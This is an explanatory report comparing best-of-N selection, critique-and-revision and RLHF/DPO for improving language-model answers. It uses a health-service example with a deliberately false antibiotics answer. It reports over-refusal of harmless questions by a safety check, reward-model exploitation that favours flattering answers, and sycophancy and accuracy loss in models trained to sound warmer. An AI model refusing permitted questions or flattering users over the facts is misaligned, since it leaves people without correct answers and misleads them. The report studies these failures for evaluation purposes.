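| Test | Examples only | After two rounds | With preference training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard | 44.1 | 69.7 | 59.0 | 69.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 61.8 | 71.2 | 66.4 | 71.6 |

Neither test uses the reward model that guided the revisions, so these gains are not just higher scores from that model. GPT-4 also preferred the procedure's answers to best-of-30 answers in 65.2% of comparisons and to best-of-60 answers in 57.5%. The procedure generated only 15 answers, but it also generated explanations and instructions, which that count leaves out.

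Revision works better when the base model sees a low-scoring answer alongside its best one. Without the low-scoring answer, the reward rose more slowly, and for models with preference training it hardly rose at all. The base model must also be able to act on the criticism. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the reward fell from round to round.

Two rounds of rewriting take about 9.3 PFLOPs per question (one PFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training a comparable model once with DPO took 72,840 PFLOPs, as much computation as two rounds of rewriting for about 7,800 questions.

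*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains the language model to predict the criticism it would receive, so that it can later criticize and revise its own answers without a separate judge. This training changes the model's weights, so only developers who control the weights can use it.

### One answer through criticism and revision

Answer C shows what a rewriting system has to get right. In this invented example, a critic goes through it phrase by phrase:

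| Original | Criticism | Revision | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry to hear you're ill. | None | Unchanged | None |
| Antibiotics should clear up your cold within days. | False, because antibiotics do not act on viruses. | Antibiotics won't help, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics only act on bacteria. Most colds pass in a week or so. | Content |
| You know your own body best, | Flatters the user and lends support to a false claim. | Deleted | Tone |
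| so asking your doctor for a course is a sensible idea. | Recommends a useless treatment and does not say when a doctor is needed. | See a doctor if you get worse or have trouble breathing. | Content |

The revised answer is close to B. Producing it depends on a critic with accurate information about what causes colds, or on a system that checks the claim against retrieved evidence.

A weaker critic might only say that the answer sounds overconfident. The edited answer could then read, "Antibiotics can often help with a cold, though everyone is different." The tone is more careful, but the claim is still false, and the user may still ask for antibiotics. An edit log should therefore record changes in tone and content separately.

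### Edits that break correct answers

A rewriting system sees right answers as well as wrong ones, and it can damage the former. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *d* the share of right answers that it breaks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the change in accuracy as

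$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

Revision therefore helps only if *p* is less than *r*/(*r* + *d*). A better base model produces fewer wrong answers that revision could correct and more right answers that it could make wrong.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often 29 open models corrected wrong answers and how often they spoiled right ones when revising their own work. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B initially answered 89.3% correctly. Revision corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but because most of its answers were already right, it lost 159 right answers and gained 122. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only when initial accuracy is below 86.5%. Across the study, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and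 9 of 26 on causal reasoning.

Revision can make correct answers wrong even when it raises overall accuracy. On school mathematics, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 25.5 percentage points. It corrected 381 answers but made 44 correct ones wrong, which was 19.1% of those the model had first got right. Only 17.4% of first attempts were right, so much of the gain may come from having a second try.

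Revision involves the same trade-off in newer models. Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 60 competition mathematics problems. It solved 46 with a single answer, 48 when it criticized and revised that answer, and 52 when it wrote three answers and chose one. Qwen3-Next solved 31 at first and 30 after revision. In both studies the models revised without human corrections or a reward model. A model trained to rewrite answers may do better, but its developer still has to measure how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones.

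### Lost meaning and needless changes

An edit can also remove correct content without adding a visible error. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human revisions of essays with revisions by GPT-5-mini based on expert comments. The model changed the meaning more, as measured by a numerical representation of each text, and tended to move different essays in the same direction, even when it was told to make minimal edits.

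Repeated rewriting loses more detail. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased medical notes five times, each time starting from its previous version. The notes remained equally useful for predicting whether a patient would return to the hospital, but became steadily less useful for assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on fine details. A check of the general message may therefore miss that a dose or a "not" has been dropped. A system that rewrites an answer several times should compare each version with the first answer as well as the previous one.

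Needless edits are easiest to study in computer code, where the smallest correct repair can be known in advance. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) finds that models often rewrite code that was not broken. The rewritten code can still pass every test, so measuring correctness alone does not reveal the problem. Telling models to preserve the original greatly reduced needless edits for most models. In prose, signs of needless editing include a large share of changed words after a minor criticism, or any change to an answer the critic found acceptable.

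Some faults come from the editing. When Wang and colleagues prompted an ordinary chat model to revise an answer based on criticism, it sometimes began with "Here's the edited response:", described its plan, or offered several versions. A user who never saw the first answer would find this confusing.

### Refusing harmless questions

A system that checks the safety of finished answers can reject too many of them. When Pan and colleagues tested the safety check RA-LLM on Llama 2 7B, it raised refusals from 5.05% to 36.12% of 753 harmless TruthfulQA questions. RA-LLM decides whether to let an answer through by randomly dropping parts of the user's request and checking how the model responds. It does not rewrite answers.

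The check helped against adversarial attacks, but it could add almost no protection against plainly harmful requests because the unmodified model already withstood 99.78% of them. For a service that receives few attacks, the main effect of the check would therefore be lost answers.

The refusal figures are approximate because Pan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for words typical of them. If those words included "sorry", answer B would be counted as a refusal. A person or a language model should read at least a sample of the supposed refusals.

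Rewriting does not have to make a model more cautious. Ji and colleagues found that Aligner often added useful information where GPT-4 had refused or said too little. But the 7-billion-parameter version of Aligner made Llama 2 70B's answers 6.6% less helpful on one of the two safety datasets. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, Li and colleagues' procedure raised accuracy from 87.8% to 90.4% for the Llama model trained only on examples.

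### Before an edit replaces the original

The original answer should remain the default until the edit has passed a comparison. For each question, the health service should log both answers, the criticism, the scores, the versions of all the models involved, and which answer the user received. It can then apply these tests:

| What to compare | When to keep the original or ask a person |
|---|---|
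| Claims, numbers, names and negations | The edit changes one that the criticism did not question |
| Share of words changed | A minor criticism led to a major rewrite |
| Refusals | The original answered a harmless question and the edit declines |
| Verdict of a judge that took no part in the editing, with the answers in both orders | The edit does not win both times |
| Form | The edit is empty, cut off, or talks about the editing |

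If the original answer contains a dangerous claim, keeping it is not safe either, so the service needs a fixed reply or a human reviewer.

The system also needs a rule for technical failures. In Yang and colleagues' programming tests, a model read three candidate programs and chose one, but sometimes returned no usable choice. Counting those cases as failures made the method 8.6 points worse than a single answer. Submitting the first available program instead made it 3.6 points better, with no extra computation. A rewriting system can return the original answer when the critic or editor fails, if that answer passes the safety checks.

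Some systems use a gate, which tries to predict from the first answer whether a revision will help, to avoid unnecessary edits. Zhang's exploratory results show that a gate can work well or fail completely. For Qwen2.5 7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model revised everything, and 86.0% with the gate. For Qwen3-Coder on causal reasoning, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1%. A developer should therefore compare a gate with both never revising and always revising.

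The final decision also depends on how bad a broken answer is. Zhang suggests giving each one a weight *λ* relative to a repaired answer. With 381 repairs and 44 broken answers, revising everything is worthwhile if *λ* is below about 8.7. A health service that considers breaking a correct answer about a drug dose ten times worse than leaving a wrong one unrepaired should reject that system, despite its gain of 25.5 points.

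## Correcting outputs or training the model with RLHF

Selection and rewriting have to be repeated for every question because the base model keeps making the same mistakes. A developer who controls the weights can train the model to make fewer of them, using the same preference pairs and often the same reward model, as OpenAI did with WebGPT.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-*N* but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. Best-of-*N* uses only the order of the scores, while RLHF also depends on the gaps between them. If a reward model ranks three answers correctly but scores them 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03, best-of-*N* picks the best answer, but RLHF gets very little training signal.

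### What RLHF optimizes

RLHF looks for a new distribution of answers, *π*, that scores well without moving too far from the base model's distribution *p*. For each prompt it maximizes

$$E_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

The first term is the average reward, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that the penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Without it, training can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

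The best distribution has a simple form. Moving a little probability from one answer to another changes the objective by the difference between their values of *r* − *β* log(*π*/*p*). At the optimum no such move can help, so this quantity must be the same for every answer to the prompt. Solving for *π* gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

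Each base probability is multiplied by exp(*r*/*β*), then divided by *Z* so that the results add up to one. Soft best-of-*N* approximates the same distribution, with *λ* in place of *β*.

Suppose the base model answers the antibiotics question with C (wrong) 50% of the time, A (short) 30% of the time and B (warm and correct) 20% of the time, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, respectively. With *β* = 1, multiplying each probability by *e* raised to its reward gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each of these by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.18 for C, 0.29 for A and 0.53 for B.

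| | C | A | B | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| RLHF solution | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Always B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |

Even a perfectly trained model would give C to 18% of users, because at this value of *β* removing C completely would increase the KL divergence penalty more than the reward. Halving *β* cuts the figure to about 4%.

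*Z* is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can calculate it in practice. Developers approximate the solution by sampling answers from the model, scoring them, and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much the model can change in each step.

### How DPO gets there from pairs alone

Direct preference optimization aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Zhao's derivation starts by solving the formula above for the reward:

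$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with *Z* is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. In the example, log(0.53/0.20) is 0.97 and log(0.18/0.50) is about −1.03. The difference is 2, which is the gap between the rewards of B and C. The probabilities that the trained model and the base model give to two answers are therefore enough to compare the answers' rewards.

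The Bradley–Terry model uses only such gaps. Substituting this one into its loss, with $y_w$ as the chosen answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one, gives the DPO loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{p(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{p(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training starts with *π* equal to *p*, so the model initially gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger changes for pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Because the formula divides by the base model's probabilities, it measures only how much the model's preferences have changed from the base model's.

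DPO is simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning, but it learns only from the pairs in its dataset. During RLHF, the reward model scores new answers as the language model changes. With DPO, the model may start writing answers unlike any that the judges compared, and nothing corrects it unless the developer collects new pairs.

### Best-of-N as a form of RLHF

Best-of-3 nearly matches the RLHF solution in the table. At the same KL divergence of 0.36, the best possible average reward is 1.39, and best-of-3 achieves 1.36.

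Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a paper from Google DeepMind, show that best-of-*N* is the exact solution to an RLHF problem with a different reward. If *Q*(*y*) is again the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than *y*, and the model rarely writes the same answer twice, best-of-*N* makes the probability of *y* proportional to

$$p(y \mid x)\, Q(y)^{N-1} = p(y \mid x)\, e^{(N-1)\log Q(y)}$$

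This is the RLHF solution with log *Q* as the reward and *β* = 1/(*N* − 1). Choosing a larger *N* is therefore like choosing a smaller *β*. Best-of-4 corresponds to *β* = 1/3 and best-of-16 to *β* = 1/15.

The logarithm lowers the reward for bad answers more than it raises the reward for excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 50th raises the reward by 3.9, while moving from the 50th to the 100th adds only 0.7. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method less prone to reward hacking. The logarithm would not help with a false answer that the reward model ranks highest, because that answer would still get the maximum reward.

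With the ordinary reward, the two methods agree only in special cases. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) shows that both leave the base model unchanged when *N* = 1 or *β* is very large, and both always return the highest-scoring answer when *N* is unlimited or *β* is near zero. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, they also become equivalent for very long answers if *N* grows exponentially with length, as *e*^(*mδ*) for *m* tokens and a constant *δ*. For 200 tokens and *δ* = 0.05, that means about 22,000 candidates, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why the methods behave alike than for predicting how a pool of 16 will perform.

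### Turning selected answers into training data

A developer can also run best-of-*N* in advance on a set of training prompts and train the model to produce the highest-scoring answers directly. In the simplest version, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate those answers. *Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models* (Ye and Ng, 2024) repeats this process over several rounds, each time generating new answers with the latest version of the model.

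Imitation shows the model what to write but not what to avoid. In Amini and colleagues' experiments with movie reviews, it did not balance high reward and low KL divergence well.

Selection can also produce better preference pairs. In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025), using best-of-5 to build the pairs for DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.5% to 26.0%. When the model kept generating new answers during training, best-of-5 raised the rate less, from 33.2% to 34.1%.

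BOND (best-of-*N* distillation) trains the model to match the whole distribution that best-of-*N* produces, and the mismatch can be measured in two ways. Forward KL divergence is large if the model rarely writes answers that best-of-*N* would return, and minimizing it amounts to imitating the answers best-of-*N* selects. Backward KL divergence is large if the model often writes answers that best-of-*N* would seldom return. Sessa and colleagues found that an equal mix of the two worked best. They also found that minimizing only forward KL spreads the model's answers too widely, while minimizing only backward KL can collapse them onto a few.

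The method doesn't need large pools of answers. Taking the best of two answers from a model that already writes best-of-2 answers is equivalent to best-of-4, so ten rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024. In J-BOND, the practical version, the model in training writes one answer at each step, and a slowly updated copy of it, the anchor, writes two. The model learns to imitate the better of the anchor's two answers and receives a penalty if its own answer scores below both. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, J-BOND achieved higher reward at the same KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did with any of the four values of *β* tested.

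Amini and colleagues' variational best-of-*N* uses PPO to minimize only the backward divergence. It first estimates each answer's percentile from a sample of the base model's answers. Increasing *N* then takes no extra computation, because *N* is a number in the formula. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-100 did best at every temperature, and the variational version came closest to it. The variational version clearly beat ordinary RLHF at low temperatures and did about as well at high ones. A larger reward model judged the summaries, so the results do not measure how people would have ranked them.

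All these methods do the computation for selection during training instead of at answer time. The model then generates only one answer, so the user doesn't wait for selection, but the model also learns the reward model's mistakes. If best-of-64 would often return the flattering answer C, a model trained to imitate best-of-64 will often write it.

### Training a model for later selection

One round of distillation can make the model at most as good as best-of-*N* sampling from the original model. A developer who plans to keep selecting among outputs at answer time can instead train the model to produce better sets of candidates.

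*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary RLHF is not the best way to train a model for best-of-n sampling, because it optimizes the average quality of a single answer. Best-of-4, for example, keeps only the best of four answers, so a model that sometimes writes excellent answers and sometimes poor ones may be more useful than one that is always fairly good.

Their method has three steps:

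1. Sample 100 answers per training prompt from the base model, and convert each reward to the share *u* of those answers that it beats.
2. Transform *u* to suit the later selection. For best-of-4, the formula *e*^(10*u*) worked well.
3. Run RLHF with the transformed reward.

The exponential makes the best answers count far more than the rest. About 63% of its total range lies between the 90th and 100th percentiles, whereas log *u* hardly changes there. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), a model trained for best-of-*N* generally learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, and more so as *N* grows.

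Balashankar and colleagues compared best-of-4 answers from a model trained with their method against best-of-4 answers from the base model. Its win rate was up to 3% higher on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries than that of the best competing training method. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time, so the smaller gain in particular might not appear if people judged the answers.

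The same idea can make a model safer against attackers who repeat a request many times and keep the most harmful reply. Here training should improve the worst answers, so the researchers used a transformation that emphasizes the low percentiles. This raised the win rate for the worst of several answers by up to 5%.

A model prepared in this way depends on selection. The transformations that worked best for best-of-4 were not the best for single answers, so a service that later turns selection off to save money may do worse than it would with ordinary RLHF.

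### Selection compared with training

Selection usually wins when researchers compare the two at equal KL divergence. In Amini and colleagues' experiment with movie reviews, best-of-*N* achieved higher rewards and win rates for a given divergence than PPO, DPO or either of two distillation methods. But KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing the two. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-*N*, both to improve quality and to reach the point where over-optimization sets in. Their formula for the gain in real quality is

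$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where *α* and *β* are fitted constants, as in their curve for best-of-*N*. Since log *d* grows much more slowly than *d*, quality also falls more slowly after its peak.

Some of the extra KL divergence doesn't affect quality, as when training leads a model to write "physician" instead of "doctor". When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal reward model scores instead, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in real quality. In the WebGPT experiment, however, people preferred the selected answers, so neither method is always better.

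The summarization test in which Nash selection matched a model trained with DPO is weaker evidence. Hosseini and colleagues found that choosing among 64 answers raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.5%. But they used only 100 prompts, so the margin of error is about nine points, and a language model judged the summaries.

The most careful comparison concerns images. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) measured how many images a base model must generate for the best one to match a single image from a version trained with reinforcement learning. The training reward was an automatic check of whether the image matched the prompt, not human preference. The base model needed about 7.5 images when a perfect judge picked the best one. With a judge available in practice, even the best of 32 did not match the trained model's single image.

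| Best-of-16 from the base model against one image from the trained model | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| Both automatic judges must accept the image | 9.3 points |
| People, first check | 5.5 points |
| People, second check | 6.5 points |

Most of the shortfall came from prompts that specified positions, such as one object to the left of another. A person looking through eight images from the base model found a correct one for 52% of these prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. On the other four fifths of the prompts, best-of-16 was about as good as training.

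The choice of judge could have reversed the conclusion. In the first check, an automatic judge similar to the training reward measured a gap almost twice as large as people did, while another, similar to the model that picked the images, measured no gap. Comparisons of selection with RLHF for language should therefore use judges unrelated to either reward model.

On cost, training is a single large expense, while selection adds a smaller one to every request. The break-even point is

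$$\text{number of questions} = \frac{\text{cost of training}}{(N-1) \times \text{cost of one answer}}$$

if the cost of scoring is small. In Bhatnagar's case, 1,000 processor-hours of training paid for themselves after about 134,000 prompts, compared with best-of-16. A health service whose training run costs as much as three million answers would break even with best-of-16 after 200,000 questions. If its guidelines change every three months and each change requires new training, it has to receive those 200,000 questions within three months.

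### Selection on top of a trained model

Most commercial models have already gone through RLHF, so buyers need to know whether selection still helps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that best-of-*N* can be added to models trained with either PPO or DPO. Ye and Ng tried it on released chat models, using a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters to select the answers:

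| Model | Test | One answer | Best of 16 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.1 | 23.9 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval 2 | 48.6 | 55.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2 72B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 46.9 | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 55.7 | 69.5 | 68.2 |
| Mistral Large | Arena-Hard | 70.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |

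Selecting from 16 answers improved every model by at least six points, including Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences. Doubling the number of answers added little. These results show that selection still helps after preference training, but not how much that training reduced the benefit, because the table does not include the same models before it.

The two gains probably do not simply add up. In the antibiotics example, selection helps less the more strongly RLHF has already shifted the model toward B:

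| Model | Average reward, one answer | Average reward, best of 4 | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 1.53 | 0.83 |
| After RLHF with *β* = 1 | 1.35 | 1.95 | 0.60 |
| After RLHF with *β* = 0.5 | 1.76 | 2.00 | 0.23 |

Using both still gives the best result. The gain shrinks partly because no answer here can beat B, and partly because a trained model writes less varied answers. With *β* = 0.5, it writes B 80% of the time, so four samples are often four copies of B.

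Experiments on tasks with checkable answers have produced conflicting results about how serious this loss of variety is. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) cites a study by Yue and colleagues that covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In that study, reinforcement learning made a single attempt more likely to succeed, but the model without this training solved more problems when allowed many attempts at each.

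*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) found a much larger and longer-lasting advantage for training when models wrote code to draw pictures. The trained model stayed ahead at every pool size tested, although its lead shrank as the pool grew. By extrapolation, the untrained model would need between a million and 100 million attempts to catch up, compared with 100 to 1,000 in Yue and colleagues' study. In Bhatnagar's experiment, with 128 attempts, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved three that the trained model did not. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved half of the 20.

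In all three cases a computer could check the result. Training on human preferences may narrow a model's answers differently, since many answers to a request for advice can be good, and a reward model that favors one style may give high scores to only some of them. A developer can measure this by sampling 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts before and after training, and comparing how much the answers differ and how much selecting among them improves the result.

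Selecting outputs with the same reward model used in RLHF also exploits that model's errors a second time. If RLHF has taught the language model to flatter because the reward model scores flattery highly, selecting with that reward model will favor the most flattering candidate. Selecting with a second reward model, trained on different labels, is safer.

### What developers have disclosed

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the final stage of training Google's widely available model included reinforcement learning based on improved versions of BOND, a descendant of best-of-*N*. The rewards came from several sources, including reward models trained on human feedback, code execution results, and correct answers to mathematics problems. The use of this method in training is not evidence that Google generates several answers when someone uses Gemma.

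The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that techniques related to best-of-*N* are often used in the "Pro" tiers of chat models, which use more computation per question. This is a general observation, not a developer's account of its own product. "Related techniques" could also mean taking the most common answer or having a model combine several drafts, neither of which needs a reward model trained on human preferences. A customer who plans to add best-of-*N* to such a tier should ask the provider what it already does, because they may be paying for selection twice.

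### Which to use

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that when preferences change, best-of-*N* needs only a new reward model, while training methods require retraining the language model, which is the most expensive part. But Hosseini and colleagues note that training is still necessary when the base model almost never writes a good answer.

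| Question | Favors correcting outputs | Favors training with RLHF or DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer change the weights? | No, the model is available only through an interface | Yes |
| How many questions will the service answer? | Fewer than the break-even number | Many more |
| How often do the stated values change? | Often, or they are still under discussion | Rarely |
| Do users want different things? | Yes, so each needs different reward weights | No, one standard suits everyone |
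| How long can users wait? | Several seconds | They expect the first words at once |
| Does the developer need to undo changes quickly? | Yes, switching off selection restores the base model's answers | No, or the earlier weights are still available |
| How often does the base model write a good answer? | At least once in every few attempts | Almost never |

When some considerations favor correcting outputs and others favor training, a developer can use both. A health service, for example, might start by selecting among candidate answers while its doctors are still revising the guidelines, and save each question with its candidates and their scores. Once the guidelines are stable and traffic has grown, it can use those records to train the model on rules that apply to every patient, such as refusing to recommend antibiotics for a cold. It would still generate a few candidates for each question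 and select among them to account for differences between patients, such as their preferences.

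## Testing whether facts changed or only style and tone

Selection, rewriting and RLHF can all raise a win rate, but judges may have preferred the new answers because they were correct or only because they were longer, warmer and more confident. Evaluators have to check the answers against known facts to find out which.

### When selection improves accuracy

Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and the system samples two answers. Both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, and in those cases the choice makes no difference to accuracy. In the other 48%, exactly one is right. If the reward model picks the right one with probability *a*, the user gets a correct answer with probability

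$$0.36 + 0.48a$$

| *a* | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 70% |
| 1 | 84% |

When only one of the two answers is right, a reward model that ignores whether answers are true picks it half the time (*a* = 0.5). The chosen answers may be much kinder, but accuracy stays at 60%. If wrong answers tend to have the tone it rewards, *a* falls below 0.5, and users get less accurate answers than the base model alone would give them. Even a perfect reward model reaches only 84% accuracy, because sometimes both answers are wrong.

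For a base model that is right with probability *p*, selecting from two answers changes accuracy by

$$p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

With *a* = 0.7, the gain is 10 points when *p* is 0.5 but only 3.6 points when *p* is 0.9. A test of easy questions will therefore show little change, however good or bad the reward model is at recognizing errors. Selecting from a larger pool of answers changes accuracy more. If the same *a* applied to every match of a four-answer knockout, accuracy would rise from 60% to 78% at *a* = 0.7 and fall from 60% to 50% at *a* = 0.4.

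The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out preference pairs, but this measures how often the model agrees with the judges, not *a*. In many of these pairs, both answers are right. A reward model could match the judges 75% of the time and still have an *a* of 0.4 if the judges often chose a confident wrong answer. To measure *a*, the health service needs several hundred pairs with one right and one wrong answer.

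### What a fair test needs

The system has to answer the same questions before and after the change, because two sets of questions are rarely equally hard. Suppose that, out of 500 answers, selection corrects 40 wrong ones and makes 60 correct ones wrong. Only those 100 questions help show whether accuracy changed, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

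Abstentions need their own column. These invented results are for 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 30 | 10 | 67% |
| More cautious system | 60 | 15 | 25 | 80% |
| Bolder system | 66 | 34 | 0 | 66% |

The cautious system looks far more accurate if the score leaves out refusals, although it gives no more right answers than the base model. The bolder system gives the most right answers and also the most wrong ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For questions about drug doses, a health service would probably choose the cautious one.

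A longer answer has more chances to contain the correct fact, so the test should compare answers of similar length or adjust for length statistically. It should also match or adjust for formatting, such as headings and lists. It should use free-text answers, since that is what users receive.

Some prompts should include a mistaken belief, because a system can answer a plain question correctly but get it wrong when the user states that belief. The service might ask whether antibiotics cure a cold, and then ask again with "I'm fairly sure they do" added.

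Three numbers help test selection: the average accuracy of all candidates, the accuracy of the selected ones, and the share of questions with at least one correct candidate. In the example with two answers and *a* = 0.7, these are 60%, 70% and 84%, so selection gained 10 of the 24 percentage points available.

### Models trained on general preferences

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) tested four open models with up to 7 billion parameters before and after preference training. The training data were about 100,000 pairs of answers compared for general helpfulness and harmlessness. The models first learned to imitate the chosen answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and were then trained with either PPO or DPO.

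Accuracy fell by an average of 25% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Most of the drop came in the supervised stage, before the models had learned anything from the rejected answers. But the models improved by 31% on a test of machine ethics.

Both percentages are probably relative to the starting figure. In the ethics test, the share of immoral actions that the models failed to recognize fell from 56.8% to about 39%, a drop of 17.5 points, or 31% of the starting figure. Measured the same way, a 25% drop in truthfulness could mean a fall from 32% to 24%. The questions had four or five options, so random guessing would score 20% to 25%.

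The ethics gain may also not reflect better moral judgment, because every action in that test was wrong and the model only had to agree that it was against human morality. In a separate test, training raised the models' rate of agreement with stereotyped statements from under 40% to over 80%. A general tendency to agree would explain both results. Li and colleagues suggest that preference data made the models more inclined to agree with users, but they offer this explanation only for the stereotype result. An ethics test that included harmless actions would show whether the models had learned to tell right from wrong.

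This is weak evidence about a service that leaves the weights fixed, because best-of-*N* has no supervised stage, where most of the damage occurred. The models were also small, and the researchers expected similar trends in larger ones but did not test any.

### Models trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), at the University of Oxford, tested tone more directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the warmer replies.

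The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

The paper's abstract nevertheless gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeats that range as the main finding. The two figures probably describe different conditions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the same study, list the gap for each model under 18 conditions. Some prompts added a sad remark, such as "Nothing seems to be going right", and some added a false belief about the answer. These are the extra errors in percentage points:

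| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sadness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

Across all conditions, the gap reached 10 points in about a third of cases, nearly all involving Mistral Small or Qwen 32B. The range of 10 to 30 points therefore applies to the harder prompts and the more susceptible models. For an ordinary question, the average of about 7 points is a better estimate, though the gap differs widely between models.

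Several checks support the conclusion that warmth caused the errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, which could have raised their error rate because the automatic grader accepted an answer if any part of it was correct. But errors still increased by 6.99 points after the researchers adjusted for length. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that Llama 8B dropped 8.6 points in general knowledge. The models therefore mostly kept their abilities, and a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

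The strongest check was to train three of the models on "cold" versions of the same replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. That the cold models did not get consistently worse is also evidence against another explanation for the warm models' results, that GPT-4o might have introduced factual errors when it made the replies warmer. The researchers inspected only a small sample of the warm replies, but they made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any such errors should have carried over into the cold training data.

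Refusals complicate the comparison slightly, because the error rates exclude them for every task except conspiracy theories. Llama 70B declined 633 medical prompts before warmth training and 50 afterward. If the original model declined the questions it was most likely to get wrong, some of the warm model's extra errors came from answering those questions. This can't explain the whole effect, since GPT-4o seldom declined before or after warmth training, and its accuracy on plain questions still fell by about 4 points.

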